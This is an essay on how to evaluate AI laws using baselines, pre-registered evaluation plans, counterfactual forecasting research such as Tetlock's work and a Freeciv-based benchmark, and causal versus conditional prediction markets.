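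A bad baseline can also distort judgments made after the fact. Suppose economists predict that a country will attract €10 billion of AI investment without a new law. The country passes the law and attracts €14 billion, and supporters say the law did no harm and may even have helped. But if similar countries without the law beat their own forecasts by 60%, this one would probably have attracted €16 billion without it, so the law cost it €2 billion. The comparison countries provide a better estimate of what would have happened without the law than the original forecast does.

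The sulphur dioxide programme had a milder version of this problem. Cheaper rail transport made low-sulphur coal more attractive to power plants, and this and other outside changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons without the rule. An evaluator who compared actual emissions with the original forecast would have credited the rule with that entire reduction. AI forecasts made a year apart can differ enormously, so the same error could easily be larger than the effect of an AI law.

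### Planning the evaluation when the rule passes

Fraas and colleagues recommend that an agency publish its evaluation plan with the final rule. The plan would specify the outcomes to measure, the period, the statistical methods, the comparison group and the arrangements for collecting data. Morgenstern also recommends calculating statistical power, to avoid spending years on a study too small to detect an effect. A bipartisan bill in the US Senate in 2019 would have required such plans for major rules.

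This would remove much of the freedom to pick a flattering start date or comparison country later. It would also make it harder for an agency to avoid an embarrassing result, which may be why few agencies volunteer to do it. The plan could include probability forecasts from the rule's supporters and opponents on the same questions. Their Brier scores would give the next legislature some idea of whose forecasts to trust, but wouldn't show whether the rule was right.

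The main AI laws require reviews, but these fall well short of such a plan. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission must consider each year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. It must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. Those reports must cover regulators' resources, the penalties imposed, and how many companies enter the market, including how many small ones. Market entry is a real outcome, but the article doesn't specify a comparison group.

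California's SB 53 requires less. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", and the emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary of reported incidents. Neither duty involves estimating what the law costs or how much harm it prevents.

The EU can still improve on this, because its high-risk duties will apply to stand-alone systems eight months before they apply to systems built into products such as medical devices. During those months, the second group can serve as a comparison for the first. The comparison would be rough, since the industries differ and companies in both groups are already preparing. The Commission would also need figures on costs, launches and wrongful decisions from both groups before the first duties begin in December 2027.

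## Counterfactual forecasts tested in simulated worlds

Nobody can score a forecast of how many AI start-ups would have left Europe without the AI Act. This makes it hard to find good judges of AI laws, because the usual way to identify good forecasters is to compare their predictions with what happened. Someone with an excellent record on real events might be no better than anyone else at saying what a different law would have done. A few researchers have tried to get round this with computer simulations, which they can rerun with one thing changed.

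### Finding good forecasters

The best evidence that some people can forecast political events comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to predict hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won using forecasts it collected from volunteers.

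*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. That figure means little alone, since it is easy to be on the right side of 50% about things that almost never happen. The method also beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%, which is more informative. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. The project also put the top 2% of its volunteers into teams of "superforecasters". Their accuracy should have fallen back the next year if they had just been lucky, but it didn't.

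Superforecasters' advantage shrank as they forecast further ahead, though. According to Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, they were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary volunteers were 80 days ahead, but in his earlier studies hardly anyone did much better than chance at five years. Expertise sometimes helps over long periods. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, in which specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. Many arguments about AI laws concern effects that would take at least five years to appear, and it isn't clear whether predicting them is more like predicting the spread of nuclear weapons or changes to borders.

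### "It almost happened"

Before the tournaments, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Many of the experts were overconfident. When their predictions failed, they explained the failure by saying, for example, that the event almost happened (which Tetlock and colleagues call the close-call defence) or that it would happen eventually (the timing defence).

People whose predictions about AI fail can easily say that the event nearly happened or that it will happen later. Suppose someone warned in 2024 that without SB 1047 an AI system would cause a catastrophe by 2026. They could now say that the hack involving OpenAI was nearly that catastrophe, or that the catastrophe is still coming. Someone who predicted that SB 53 would drive OpenAI out of California could say that the company came close to leaving, or that it will leave once the fines go up.

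These replies are sometimes valid. A near miss can be evidence of danger, and a prediction about 2030 can't have failed yet. But people should apply the same standard to both sides. Someone who counts a contained hack as a near-catastrophe should also count a company that drew up plans to leave but stayed as a near-exodus. Such replies are also more credible from people who said in advance what would count as a near miss and when they would give up on the prediction.

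People don't even need a defence for counterfactual claims. In the early 1990s, Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives thought it probably would, and liberals thought it probably wouldn't. The answers followed ideology so closely that the question measured political views as well as any other item on a scale designed to do so. Both sides agreed that history could easily have gone differently, since Reagan nearly died in a shooting in 1981, but they disagreed about what would have followed. Similarly, everyone accepts that Newsom could have signed SB 1047, but people disagree about what California would look like if he had.

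In the 80,000 Hours interview *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock compared this to running a medical trial and making up the control group's data.

### The FOCUS programme

In 2017 IARPA announced a programme, FOCUS, to find out whether people could get better at such judgments. Intelligence agencies often review their failures and conclude that a different method would have worked. But according to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there was little evidence that the lessons from such reviews were usually right.

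Tetlock entered the competition with a team, and in 2019 he described how one part of it worked. Computer-controlled civilisations played a full game of Civilization V, a strategy game about building empires. The forecasters could study everything that had happened, then had to say how the game would have gone if something had been different at, for example, turn 100. The organisers knew the answer because they could rerun the game with the change. The forecasters weren't allowed to rerun it or use machine learning, so they were in about the same position as an analyst studying a real war.

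Tetlock had expected good players to be good forecasters, but some people who knew the game very well made inaccurate forecasts. Others who knew little did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. If the same is true of AI policy, experience writing laws or running AI companies may not make someone a good judge of what a different law would have done. He was describing research in progress, though, and gave no figures.

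Very few results from FOCUS are public. IARPA now says the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past and that hundreds of people took part, but its summary gives no measure of their accuracy. One contractor developed a five-stage method for considering several possible explanations. Charles River Analytics' *The "What If" Continuum* puts that contractor's award at $4.5 million. The abstract of *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team used the method on five sets of counterfactual problems, but not whether it worked.

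The most useful result comes from a conference poster, *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021). Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about one of five simulations, and the researchers compared ways of combining the three members' answers. Including each person's earlier forecasts along with their final ones helped the most. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about "factual outcomes" did slightly worse than weighting everyone equally.

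That is a little worrying for anyone who hopes to pick counterfactual judges by their record on real events. But the difference was tiny (0.0019 on the poster's error measure, reported without a margin of error), and "factual outcomes" may refer only to how well people identified what had already happened in the simulation. The poster also omits the teams' overall accuracy, and after a programme that cost millions of dollars, the public still can't tell whether trained people are good at counterfactuals.

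### Freezing a game and changing one thing

ForecastBench-Sim, which Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, introduced in June, applies a similar idea to AI models. It uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. A counterfactual question works like this:

1. Five computer-controlled civilisations play to turn 60, and the researchers freeze the game.
2. A written report describes each civilisation's cities, technology, money and history up to that turn.
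3. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing in the copy.
4. The model reads the report, learns about the change and forecasts what will happen on later turns.
5. The researchers run the altered copy and score the forecasts against it.

Most published results come from ordinary forecasts, which leave out the change. Lee and colleagues asked 4,655 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a civilisation called Komi would have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and 2,310 questions with numerical answers. For the nine models that completed every part of the test, average Brier scores on the yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the best model was only somewhat better than that and the worst was clearly worse. All nine answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so they had understood the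 report but were bad at predicting the game.

The counterfactual part was a pilot that either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. To measure whether a model used this information well, the researchers scored two of its forecasts against the altered game, one that took account of the change and one that didn't. Suppose a model gives Komi a 30% chance of passing 25 cities in the ordinary game and 45% if it becomes a republic, and in the altered game Komi passes 25. The first forecast has a squared error of 0.49 and the second about 0.30, a gain of 0.19. The average gain was positive for all nine models, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

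This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models understood what a republic does. If a model's forecasts were too low to begin with, raising them would improve its score even if the republic had no effect. Lee, Merrill and colleagues released a larger version of the benchmark in November (*ForecastBench-Sim*, 2026), and its results give some reason to suspect this. On Freeciv questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, the forecasts of all 24 models tested were too low on average. A better test would have models forecast the difference between the two versions of the game, which is the effect of the change.

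The June paper also includes a placebo test with another model, Claude Opus 4.5. The model's Brier score was 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, but 0.360 with the real switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the change and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but a score of 0.360 is much worse than always saying 50%. The model may have responded strongly and wrongly, or the altered game may have been harder to predict. Knowing about the switch could even have improved its forecasts, if the original ones would have scored worse still in the altered game.

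Ten people also answered 24 numerical questions about two games in a pilot. Their average error was 0.171. Combining their answers reduced it to 0.154, still slightly above the 0.152 they would have got by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. These were ordinary forecasts too, so the pilot shows only that people can do the task, not that they can judge counterfactuals.

### A republic is simpler than a statute

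Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that Civilization resembles the real world in having many causes that affect each other, moves that players can't take back, and a lot of chance. He said that whether skill at the game would carry over to the real world was "complicated".

An AI law differs from a switch to a republic in Freeciv because the people it affects can change or avoid it. Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, the EU postponed its high-risk duties, and many Italians probably got around the ChatGPT ban within days. Freeciv's players follow fixed rules, so they can't lobby to delay the switch. The switch also happens exactly when the researchers make it, whereas a forecaster judging SB 1047 has to guess how strictly California would have enforced it.

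Doing well in the game is therefore weak evidence that someone can judge a law. Doing badly is a worse sign, because someone who can't work out what 500 gold will do under fixed rules probably can't work out what a large fine would have done in California. (A lawyer who has never played a strategy game might be an exception.)

Simulations can also reveal forecasting errors that occur outside them. In the November study, the AI models set their upper estimates too low. Outcomes should exceed a well-judged 75th-percentile estimate a quarter of the time, but in Freeciv they exceeded the models' estimates 55.8% of the time at 150 turns ahead. When Lee and colleagues gave models historical data on American measles cases, the figure at 20 weeks ahead was 82.3%. A model with this fault would probably also underestimate how much investment could grow without an AI law, and so make the law look less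 costly than it was.

The June study continued each game only once, so a war that broke out by chance in the altered copy would have looked like an effect of the republic. The November study also corrected for chance, by continuing each frozen game 1,000 times and treating the share of runs in which an event happened as the event's true probability.

### Two meanings of "if"

The question "How likely is job growth if the state passes an AI law?" has two meanings. The first, P(Y | X), is the probability of growth (Y) among cases in which a state passes such a law (X). The second, P(Y | do(X)), is the probability of growth if somebody imposes the law, whether or not the state would have chosen it. Judging the law requires the second. The two probabilities can differ a great deal because states that pass AI laws may differ from other states, just as cities that buy police technology differ from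 other cities.

This is a problem for conditional prediction markets, which some people propose as a guide to policy. An ordinary prediction market sells contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so the price is roughly the probability traders give the event. In a conditional market, the organisers cancel all trades and return the money if the condition isn't met. A state could open one market on whether AI jobs will grow by 10% if it passes a law and another on whether they will grow by 10% if it doesn't, then compare the prices.

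In this invented example, traders don't know whether the state's AI industry is strong or weak, and think each is equally likely. Legislators know more from talking to employers, and are more likely to regulate a strong industry.

| | Strong industry | Weak industry |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the state passes the law | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of 10% job growth with the law | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of 10% job growth without it | 70% | 30% |

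The law lowers the chance of growth by 10 percentage points in both cases. But if the state passes it, there is an 80% chance that the industry is strong, so

P(growth | law) = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%,

P(growth | no law) = 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%.

Contracts would cost about 52 cents in the first market and 38 cents in the second, and the law would seem to raise the chance of growth by 14 points. The traders have made no mistake, because passing the law really is a sign of a strong industry. To find the law's effect, the state needs

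P(growth | do(law)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%,

P(growth | do(no law)) = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%.

### Can better markets fix this?

A defender of conditional markets can reply that the error arises only because the vote reveals something traders didn't know. If they had known that the industry was strong, the prices would have been 60 and 70 cents, and the difference would have been correct. The state could publish everything legislators have seen, let their staff trade, and keep the markets open until just before the vote. This would help, and traders would need to know only what affects both the vote and job growth. But legislators hear much in private, and nobody could be sure that the prices reflected all of it.

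Ordinary comparisons between states have the same problem, as defenders can point out. But a researcher comparing states can at least look at earlier trends to see whether the states were already different, which isn't possible with a single pair of prices.

The strongest remedy is to make some decisions at random and have the markets pay out only on those. Suppose the state lets a coin toss decide in 5% of cases. If the markets pay out however the decision was made, the law would still seem to raise the chance of growth by about 13 points, because legislators usually decide. If they pay out only when the coin decides, passing the law is no longer a sign of a strong industry, and the prices should be 40 and 50 cents.

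Traders would then get their money back 95% of the time, so they would have little reason to study the question carefully. Voters might also object to deciding at random whether to pass a law. They would probably mind less if a regulator chose at random which companies to audit first, and a market could predict how the audits would change those companies' behaviour. But that would measure only the effect of an earlier audit, not the effect of the whole law.

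### AI systems as judges

AI systems have recently become much better at forecasting real events. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compared a team of ten AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions in early 2026. The bots trailed by an average of 1.25 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had trailed by 20.03 points. The team result slightly overstates how well the individual bots forecast, since nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

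If AI models were also good at counterfactuals, someone could spend an afternoon asking one what would have happened under a hundred versions of SB 1047. A model whose training data ended before September 2024 wouldn't know what happened after the veto, so hindsight couldn't bias its answers. But the training cutoffs that companies report aren't always reliable, and a model that searches the web can find later information even when the search is limited to earlier dates.

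The evidence on whether their skill carries over is thin. In one part of the November study, models predicted how many of 5,000 simulated people would catch a disease if 25%, 50% or 90% were vaccinated. Among 17 models, those that did better at this also tended to do better on ForecastBench, which uses real-world questions. The correlation was 0.45, but its 95% interval ran from −0.14 to 0.88, so there may be no relationship.

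All 23 models with complete answers did better on the vaccination questions than a simple rule that ignored the vaccine. But the researchers had told the models that the vaccine cut the risk of infection by 95% per exposure. Nobody can tell a forecaster how much an audit requirement reduces the risk of an AI accident, and that is most of what people are arguing about.

Freeciv gave less encouraging results on P(Y | X). The researchers asked models for a forecast, revealed a later event in the game, and asked again. When the new fact made a real difference, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. For AI laws, the amount matters most, because nearly everyone agrees that compliance costs discourage some investment, but not on whether they discourage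 1% or 30% of it.

Every model also overestimated the chance of rare events in a city-building game, with average forecasts between 5% and 30% for events whose true probability averaged 1.5%. Some overestimation was expected, because the researchers had selected events that were in fact rare, and a forecaster who couldn't tell which events were rare would give them too high a probability. Still, I would be wary of an AI model's estimate of how likely a catastrophe was without SB 1047. The researchers used the lowest reasoning settings where they could, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

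Other problems wouldn't show up in a game. AI models learn from what people write, and people's beliefs about counterfactuals tend to follow their politics. If five models give the same forecast, that Europe would have had more large AI developers without the AI Act, it may just be because they were trained on the same articles. AI laws also regulate the companies that make the best models, so a model's assessment of SB 1047 deserves the same caution as its maker's.

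A fairer test would use real counterfactuals that an experiment can estimate. If a regulator chose at random which companies to audit first, people and AI models could predict how those companies would differ from the rest before anyone saw the results. Doing well on twenty such experiments would be much better evidence that a forecaster can judge an AI law than correctly predicting how many cars Tesla would deliver.
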